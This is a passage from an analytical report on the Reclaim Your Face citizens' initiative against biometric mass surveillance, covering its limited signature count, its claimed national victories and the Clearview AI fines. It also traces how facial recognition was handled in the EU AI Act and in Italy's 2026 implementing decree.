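The identity requirements may have mattered more. In the European Commission's *Organisers’ assessment of the application of Regulation (EU) 2019/788* (2023), a survey with only 16 replies, organisers most often named citizens' reluctance to give personal data as an obstacle to collecting signatures. This was awkward for a privacy campaign, because its natural supporters are the people most likely to hesitate before typing an identity number into a website. EDRi's guide explained the encryption and Germany's official security check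 of the system in detail, but few people will read several paragraphs about data protection before signing a petition.

Organisers in the same survey said that NGOs, influencers, media coverage and large petition platforms such as Avaaz and WeMove had helped them, but did not list targeted advertising. The two whose initiatives had reached the Commission, on pesticides and animal rights, attributed their success to choosing a popular topic. *European Citizens’ Initiatives*, by the Brussels think tank Friends of Europe, similarly argues that the successful initiatives are those that stir strong emotions and have substantial organisational resources. Biometric surveillance was harder to explain than caged animals, and Jakubowska later described the difficulty of turning "a quite heavy policy message" into something people could relate to their daily lives.

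A large coalition helps, but the number of organisations is a poor guide to how many people they can mobilise. The University of Luxembourg's *The European Citizens Initiative* (2024) says that essentially only professional organisations, large coalitions and networks can run an ECI successfully. The Reclaim Your Face campaign said its 76 organisations represented just over half a million supporters. Even if all of them had been eligible and had signed, the campaign would have needed almost as many signatures again from outside. It recruited far fewer people. By comparison, seven students who wanted a tax on aviation fuel collected around 74,000 signatures for their own ECI.

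*Too Far to Reach?* (Vidačak, Munta and Matan, 2025) examines why Croatians rarely sign ECIs. It found that people did not know about the instrument, doubted that it achieved anything and found the procedure complicated. Strong involvement by civil society groups and targeted communication helped. The evidence came from interviews and student focus groups in one country, but it is consistent with the experience of Reclaim Your Face, which had committed groups but no cheap way to reach strangers.

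Stop Destroying Videogames, a later initiative for publishers to leave games playable after ending support, showed that a digital subject can attract a million signatures. It passed that threshold in 2025 after popular YouTubers took it up, and was one of four initiatives to pass a million within a few months, according to the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. Its supporters also had to give identity data. The advertising decision therefore explains at most part of Reclaim Your Face's shortfall. The campaign needed nearly thirteen times as many signatures as it got. It also had little money, a difficult message and no mass audience of its own.

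### Political influence without a million signatures

The campaign's closing statement quotes an unnamed insider at the European Economic and Social Committee calling the initiative the "most politically powerful ECI ever". *Other Stories*, published by the European Citizens' Initiative Forum, an EU advice service for organisers, gives the quotation as "perhaps the most politically powerful ECI ever". It also credits the initiative with "outsized influence", but cites the campaign's own web pages. The quotation is weak evidence of the initiative's power because the speaker is anonymous and the Forum promotes ECIs.

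A better reason to think the initiative could have mattered is that Reclaim Your Face was collecting signatures while the EU was drafting the AI Act. Its lobbyists could try to change that text and did not need the Commission to start a new one. EDRi planned to show undecided members of the European Parliament how many people in their own countries wanted a ban. The timing helped because even a successful ECI often leads to no legislation. The Good Lobby, a civic advocacy group, describes the effect of successful initiatives on the Commission's agenda as marginal, and *From Petition to Policy* (2026), a study of the ten that had succeeded, also notes their limited legislative impact.

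That tactic works only where there are enough signatures to impress politicians. Almost 30,000 German signatures could interest a German politician, but the other 26 countries produced about 48,000 between them. An opponent could also point to the total as a sign that few Europeans cared. The ECI did give dozens of groups a common demand, a deadline and a reason to contact politicians, though it is hard to separate that benefit from the work they would have done anyway.

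### Karlsruhe, Serbia and Portugal

The closing statement also lists national victories. In May 2021, authorities in the German city of Karlsruhe dropped a plan for cameras that would analyse passers-by and flag conspicuous behaviour, after the local branch of the Chaos Computer Club complained. EDRi's *Victories* attributes the decision to the club's "timely intervention". The order of events makes that plausible, but neither EDRi nor the campaign gives the city's reasons, which could have included cost or legal doubts.

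The technology continued to spread. Mannheim, in the same German state, had been testing behaviour-recognition cameras since 2018 with software from a Fraunhofer institute in Karlsruhe. Hamburg began testing the institute's software in 2023.

In September 2021, the Serbian government withdrew a draft police law that would have legalised biometric video surveillance. EDRi says the coalition pressured it to do so. Serbia is outside the EU, so the ECI could not have changed its law and most Serbians could not sign. SHARE Foundation did most of the local work, and its campaign "Thousands of Cameras" collected more than 16,800 signatures on a separate petition. By March 2021, its map of Belgrade's cameras covered 473 locations, while the interior ministry's website listed 243.

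Serbia's data protection commissioner was at least as important. According to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Biometrics in Belgrade*, which SHARE Foundation staff wrote, the commissioner twice rejected the ministry's assessment of the system's risks and found that the police had no legal basis for processing biometric data from it. The draft law would have supplied that basis. It also covered policing in general, so ministers may have had other reasons to withdraw it. The ministry published another draft with biometric provisions in December 2022, and the government withdrew that one too within weeks, though the cameras stayed up.

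The campaign gives a misleading account of Portugal. It says the government proposed a law on video surveillance and facial recognition, the Portuguese group D3 led the opposition, and "the proposal was later withdrawn". In fact, Portugal enacted a video surveillance law in December 2021. Parliament removed the biometric part, and the law forbids police to capture or process biometric data with these systems, but it also lets them use cameras more widely, including on drones and officers' uniforms.

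D3 had campaigned against the bill, and the national data protection authority had also criticised it. EDRi and other groups had written to the main political parties. The Socialist government had no majority, so it needed votes from other parties. The coalition helped restrict facial recognition, but the police still got the cameras.

### The complaints against Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the web and built a searchable database of faces. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and receive matching photographs with links to where they appeared. In May 2021 Privacy International, the Hermes Center, Homo Digitalis and the Austrian privacy group noyb filed coordinated complaints with regulators in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the United Kingdom.

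The link between the groups' work and the result is much clearer in the Clearview cases. In March 2022 the Italian regulator fined Clearview €20 million and ordered it to delete its data on people in Italy, after complaints from campaign partners and from people including Coluccini, the ECI's co-representative. The Greek regulator fined Clearview the same amount in July, after Homo Digitalis filed a complaint on behalf of one of its members, Marina Zacharopoulou. France fined the company another €20 million in October.

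The ECI contributed little to these decisions. The complaints relied on existing privacy law, and noyb was not on the campaign's list of partners. Regulators could also act without the 2021 complaints, as the Dutch authority did when it fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024. EDRi also counts a January 2021 decision in Hamburg as a victory, but the complaint behind it predated the campaign, and the regulator ordered Clearview to delete only the complainant's biometric data.

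Collecting the fines from Clearview has been harder. The company has no office in the EU and disputes that European privacy law applies to it. France imposed a further €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying the first order. The British regulator announced a provisional fine of over £17 million, then reduced it to £7.5 million in 2022. Clearview won its appeal the following year because a tribunal found that the regulator had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal reversed that finding in October 2025 and sent the case back. European regulators had already found Clearview's database illegal under existing law, so a new ban would be similarly hard to enforce against any company that keeps its staff and money elsewhere.

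## Facial recognition in the EU AI Act, 2021–2026

The Commission published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021, two months into the signature drive. It proposed to ban police from using real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. Police could still use it to look for victims of crime and missing children, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to locate people suspected of any of 32 types of offence, if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. They would need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, but in an emergency they could ask for it during the search or afterwards.

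The prohibition did not cover shops, stadiums or public bodies other than the police. The draft classed retrospective identification as "high-risk", a category that allows a technology but requires testing, documentation and human oversight.

### Parliament moves towards a full ban

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, went much further. On 21 June 2021 they called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in publicly accessible spaces, covering gait, voice and fingerprints as well as faces, with no exception for the police.

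The European Parliament took a similar position on 6 October 2021, when it voted 377 to 248 for a resolution on the use of AI in policing. Members asked for a permanent ban on automated recognition in public spaces and a ban on police use of private face databases such as Clearview AI's. The resolution was not binding, and Parliament still had to agree its amendments to the AI Act.

In May 2022, 53 organisations wrote to members asking that those amendments make the prohibition cover every public and private operator, include retrospective identification and have no exceptions.

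Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It would have banned real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces for everyone. The centre-right European People's Party tried to restore exceptions for missing people and terrorist threats, but lost the vote. Members also added a ban on scraping photographs to build face databases. Parliament's position was the closest any EU institution came to writing the campaign's demand into the Act, though police could still have searched recorded footage for suspects in serious crimes with a court's authorisation.

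### Governments and the December 2023 compromise

National governments had agreed their own position in December 2022, keeping the Commission's exceptions and adding another for threats to critical infrastructure. They mainly argued that police should not have to ignore a tool that could find an abducted child or stop an attack, and many also regarded security as a national responsibility. Italy's interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, argued for facial recognition as a tool against ordinary crime. In 2023 he was considering facial recognition cameras for Rome, Milan and Naples, according to Biometric Update's *Italy considers new biometric surveillance pilots amidst opposition's concerns*, and said that safety and privacy had to be balanced. Germany's coalition, by contrast, had promised in 2021 to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces.

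In January 2025 the journalists' group Investigate Europe reported, based on minutes of closed meetings of EU ambassadors, that French officials had led efforts to widen the exceptions for police and keep national security outside the Act. France had legalised AI-assisted video surveillance in May 2023 for the 2024 Paris Olympics, but that law expressly excluded facial recognition, so the Games alone don't explain the French position.

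Negotiators for Parliament and the governments reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks. Parliament gave up its full ban on real-time use in return for a shorter list of offences, more conditions on each search and the ban on scraping. The governments also dropped their exception for critical infrastructure. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025.

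### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5(1)(h) prohibits a use only if it meets four conditions, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* takes from the Commission's 2025 guidelines. The system must carry out remote biometric identification, work in real time, operate in a publicly accessible space, and be used for law enforcement.

A police van that compares passers-by with a watchlist meets all four conditions. If police search yesterday's CCTV footage, the search isn't in real time. A supermarket that scans for known shoplifters on its own behalf isn't engaged in law enforcement, though it would be if it acted for the police. Border posts and migration detention centres don't count as publicly accessible. Under the guidelines, police can't avoid the prohibition by adding a short delay to the video, and a sign declaring a square private doesn't make it private.

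Even when all four conditions hold, a member state may allow real-time RBI for three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- locating or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II of the Act, such as murder, rape or drug trafficking, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

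These exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law adopting them. A country can adopt all three, some or none, and without such a law, real-time police use is completely banned. Where a law exists, the police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A court or an independent administrative authority must then authorise each use in advance, and the police must notify two regulators. In a genuine emergency, the police can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

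The purpose of the search must also be to confirm a specific person's identity. This requirement limits who can be on the watchlist, but not how many passers-by the camera scans.

### Retrospective identification

The Act still allows facial recognition searches of recorded footage but classes them as high-risk. Under Article 26(10), police searching for a suspect or a convicted offender must obtain authorisation beforehand or request it within 48 hours, and must limit the search to what a specific investigation requires. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of one or a missing person. They don't need authorisation to make the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. This exception is large, because most officers probably want the software for putting a name to an unknown face on CCTV.

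These rules do not apply yet. Under the 2024 text, most high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to December 2027, according to *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia* (Padella, 2026). The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply, so some police software could escape the new requirements for years.

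The delay probably affects live searches as well, because the requirement that two trained people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it is one of the high-risk duties. Article 5 already forbids decisions with adverse legal effects, such as an arrest, based solely on the system's output, but it doesn't specify how many people have to check.

EDRi's guide for activists, *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), argued that retrospective police searches would be "de-facto banned" until a country updated its law to meet the Act's conditions. This is a generous reading, because Article 26 allows countries to pass stricter laws but, unlike Article 5, doesn't require a new national law before police can use the technology. The EU's older directive on police data provides a better argument, since it already requires a basis in law for processing biometric data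 and allows it only where strictly necessary.

### Belu's objections and the final text

In her August 2021 article, Belu made four specific criticisms of the Commission's draft. Lawmakers dealt with them very unevenly.

Belu objected that the prohibition ignored equally invasive uses by private companies and by authorities other than the police. The Act still has that gap. EDRi told activists in 2024 that the Act already prohibited such uses, but the Future of Privacy Forum, following the Commission's guidelines, says the high-risk rules apply to a company that scans for criminals on its own behalf. The Forum's reading fits Article 5 better. The gap in EU law as a whole is much smaller, because a shop would still have to comply with the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which forbids most processing of biometric data for identification.

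Her complaint about broad exceptions had more effect. The list of offences fell from 32 to 16, and the maximum sentence an offence must carry to qualify rose from at least three years to at least four. Police must also seek emergency authorisation within 24 hours, whereas the draft set no deadline. But the exception for missing children now covers missing people of any age, and words such as "foreseeable" leave room for argument about when a terrorist threat justifies a live search. Countries also define the listed offences differently, so the same conduct could justify a live search in one country but not in another.

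Belu's warning that police could identify people afterwards still holds. The final Act adds conditions in Article 26 that the draft lacked, but these do little for a protester who fears identification if police search the footage the next morning. Hungary showed the danger in 2025, when its parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition against people who attended them. Whether this use of facial recognition breaches Article 5 depends partly on how quickly police compare the images.

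She also wrote that the draft made Clearview's databases "completely ok" for police to use. This was an overstatement even then, because Sweden's data protection authority had fined the Swedish police about €250,000 in February 2021 for using Clearview unlawfully. The final Act largely addresses her concern. Article 5(1)(e) prohibits anyone, including companies and police, from selling or using AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV. It has no exception for serious crime. A police force might argue that searching a finished database neither creates nor expands it, but that would be difficult with a service like Clearview, which keeps adding photographs.

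### Whether the ban is a real limit

In its 2024 guide, EDRi calls the bans "full of holes" and warns that the Act could become a blueprint for the surveillance it was supposed to stop. According to EDRi, no EU country had explicitly legalised live facial recognition in public before the Act. Any government that wants to legalise it now has a list of acceptable purposes and procedures, and can present the resulting law as compliance with EU rules.

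The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, considers the same provisions a serious obstacle to police use. It calls the limits "a feature, not a bug", because a police force needs a national law, a rights assessment and outside authorisation before it can lawfully deploy the technology. But the Forum expects practice to differ considerably between countries, since each chooses its own exceptions and authorising body.

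Both readings are partly right. Before February 2025, a police force could run a facial recognition trial first and argue about its legality later, as happened at Brussels airport. Now its government has to pass a law in public before the police can start. EDRi called the default ban a win, but a government with enough votes can pass such a law, so the strength of the ban depends mostly on national parliaments. EDRi therefore urged activists to campaign against these national laws, and saw support in Austria and Germany.

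### Italy before the 2026 decree

Italy is the best test so far because its regulator and parliament had both restricted facial recognition before its government decided to use the Act's exceptions.

The Italian data protection authority, known as the Garante, acted first. On 25 March 2021 it adopted an opinion against SARI Real Time, a system the interior ministry had bought to compare faces from a network of cameras with a police watchlist. It announced the opinion on 16 April. The Garante found no adequate legal basis for the system. Its *Facial recognition* (2021) lists what a suitable law would have to settle, including who could go on the watchlist and what would follow a false match. The ministry planned to immediately delete the images of people who didn't match. The Garante replied that scanning everyone could still turn targeted surveillance into universal surveillance, as Biometric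 Update's *Real time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority* reported. The Court of Appeal in *Bridges* had judged much the same intrusion negligible.

The opinion concerned only one police system, and another version of SARI, which searches stored photographs, remained in use. Parliament's separate moratorium, passed in December 2021, was broader. It suspended the installation and use of video surveillance with facial recognition in public places, initially until the end of 2023. Private operators such as cinemas and supermarkets could not install these systems. Police could install them with the Garante's approval, which courts and prosecutors did not need.

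Parliament has extended the moratorium twice, most recently to 31 December 2027. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026) says that in practice the moratorium affects only retrospective identification, because the AI Act already banned police use of live facial recognition in countries without a law permitting it. The Italian coalition includes the Hermes Center, a founder of Reclaim Your Face.

None of this reliably stopped the interior ministry from using facial recognition. The investigative news outlet IrpiMedia found that a facial recognition system at Rome's Olympic Stadium operated from 2021 to 2025, photographing each person seven times at the entrance. The Garante secured its suspension only in May 2025. The Rete says the authorities repeatedly invoked state secrecy when it asked how police use the technology.

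### The 2026 decree and the Commission's warning

On 24 June 2026, the Italian government sent parliament a draft decree to implement the AI Act. Article 8 covered live identification, and Article 10 covered facial recognition at places and events with public-order concerns. Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, objected that Article 10 would create face databases of everyone who attended. *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a submission to the Camera dei deputati, parliament's lower house, asked members to demand the article's complete removal.

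On 30 July a European Commission spokesperson said there was "a clear ban" on facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026), but Eunews also quoted the spokesperson as acknowledging "strictly limited exceptions". The Commission had issued a warning at a press briefing but had not opened legal proceedings. The government replied that Italy would continue to respect EU law. A committee of the lower house postponed its vote on the draft after Forza Italia, a governing party, objected, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition, what does the majority want to do*.

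The cabinet approved an amended text on 4 August, and the government published it as Legislative Decree 160/2026 on 15 September. The decree took effect on 30 September. Italy has adopted all three of the Act's purposes for live searches. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) describes searches to prevent serious threats and to find missing people and victims, and Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a legal news summary, adds fugitives and suspects in certain crimes. Police must build a comparison database for each purpose and delete it when the authorisation expires. They may not use databases scraped from the web.

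The government kept a weaker version of Article 10 for stadiums, marches and similar events. Police may keep images of faces for seven days and link them to the identity details on people's tickets. According to Vinciguerra (2026), in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, they may run facial recognition only after a crime, and only on someone already under suspicion. This version removes the routine biometric scan but still lets police hold the pictures and names of people who have done nothing wrong.

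The most disputed part is who authorises a search. For preventive live searches, Il Post says a police chief applies to the public prosecutor, who decides when, how and for how long officers may use the system. In an emergency, the police can start after telling the prosecutor, even orally. They then have 24 hours to request authorisation, and the prosecutor has another 24 to decide. Deputy justice minister Francesco Paolo Sisto said that prosecutors and judges would share the supervision, but did not explain how. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) refers to authorisation by the "judicial authority", which in Italy can mean either a prosecutor or a judge.

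The distinction matters because a prosecutor is a party to the criminal case, and Italian law normally leaves comparable decisions to a judge. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice ruled that an Estonian prosecutor could not authorise access to phone records because the same office directed the investigation and could bring the prosecution. The ruling doesn't decide whether the Italian decree satisfies Article 5, since it concerned a different EU law and Italian prosecutors are independent of the government, but it gives a defendant or a campaign group a good argument in court.

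Italian police gained legal permission to use real-time facial recognition on 30 September 2026. The headline of McConvey's Biometric Update article the next day, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (2026), announced that live use had begun, but the permission is not evidence that any Italian force has yet run a live search. Zazoom's *Da oggi la Polizia può usare le telecamere IA* (2026) notes that the law doesn't provide for automatic or continuous use.

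The decree also makes it unclear whom the moratorium still binds. Parliament suspended facial recognition until the end of 2027 or until it adopted comprehensive legislation, whichever came first. A decree about police work can hardly count as comprehensive legislation for private operators such as supermarkets, so they probably remain bound. It is less clear whether the police still need the Garante's approval for retrospective searches.

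### The campaign's influence on the law

EDRi's 2024 guide says the partial ban in the Commission's draft showed that lawmakers "were already listening" to Reclaim Your Face. The timing gives this claim some support. In late 2020, Vestager saw no need for further rules, and a version of the draft that leaked in April 2021 still treated police use of remote biometric identification as high-risk. Forty members of the European Parliament then wrote to the Commission to ask for a ban. The official text, published a week after the leak, prohibited the practice with exceptions.

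Before the campaign began, the Commission had considered banning facial recognition in public spaces for three to five years, according to a paper leaked in January 2020, but it dropped the proposal. Officials therefore already knew the option and the arguments for it. The campaign may have helped revive the proposal, along with members of Parliament and other rights groups pressing for the same thing.

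In 2021, Belu wrote that almost 300 members of the European Parliament supported the call for a ban and that the EU's two main privacy regulators had announced "formal support" for it. The regulators did recommend a ban that was in some ways broader than the campaign's, but the Commission had asked for their advice on its own draft, and their agreement with the campaign doesn't show that it persuaded them.

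Parliament's texts are the best evidence of the campaign's influence. In its October 2021 resolution, Parliament asked the Commission to ban biometric processing that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces, to use infringement proceedings if necessary, and to stop funding research likely to result in such surveillance. Jakubowska and Naranjo had made all three demands in very similar words in their 2020 paper, and the Commission had declined to register the demand about research funding as part of the ECI. The overlap is too specific to be a coincidence. Parliament's 2023 position also gave the 53 organisations most of what they had asked for on real-time use.

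Belu's contribution is hard to separate from her colleagues'. Her article appeared nine months before the 2022 letter and made the same main criticisms, but these were the coalition's common position, and Jakubowska led its advocacy.

The campaign had much less success with national governments, which insisted on exceptions in 2022 and largely got them in 2023. In Italy, the Rete calls its work "fundamental" to the latest extension of the moratorium. Riccardo Magi of the small liberal party +Europa proposed the amendment, but he has a long record on civil liberties and might have done so anyway. The changes to the Italian decree followed the Commission's warning and Forza Italia's objections, which probably influenced the cabinet more than anything the campaigners submitted.
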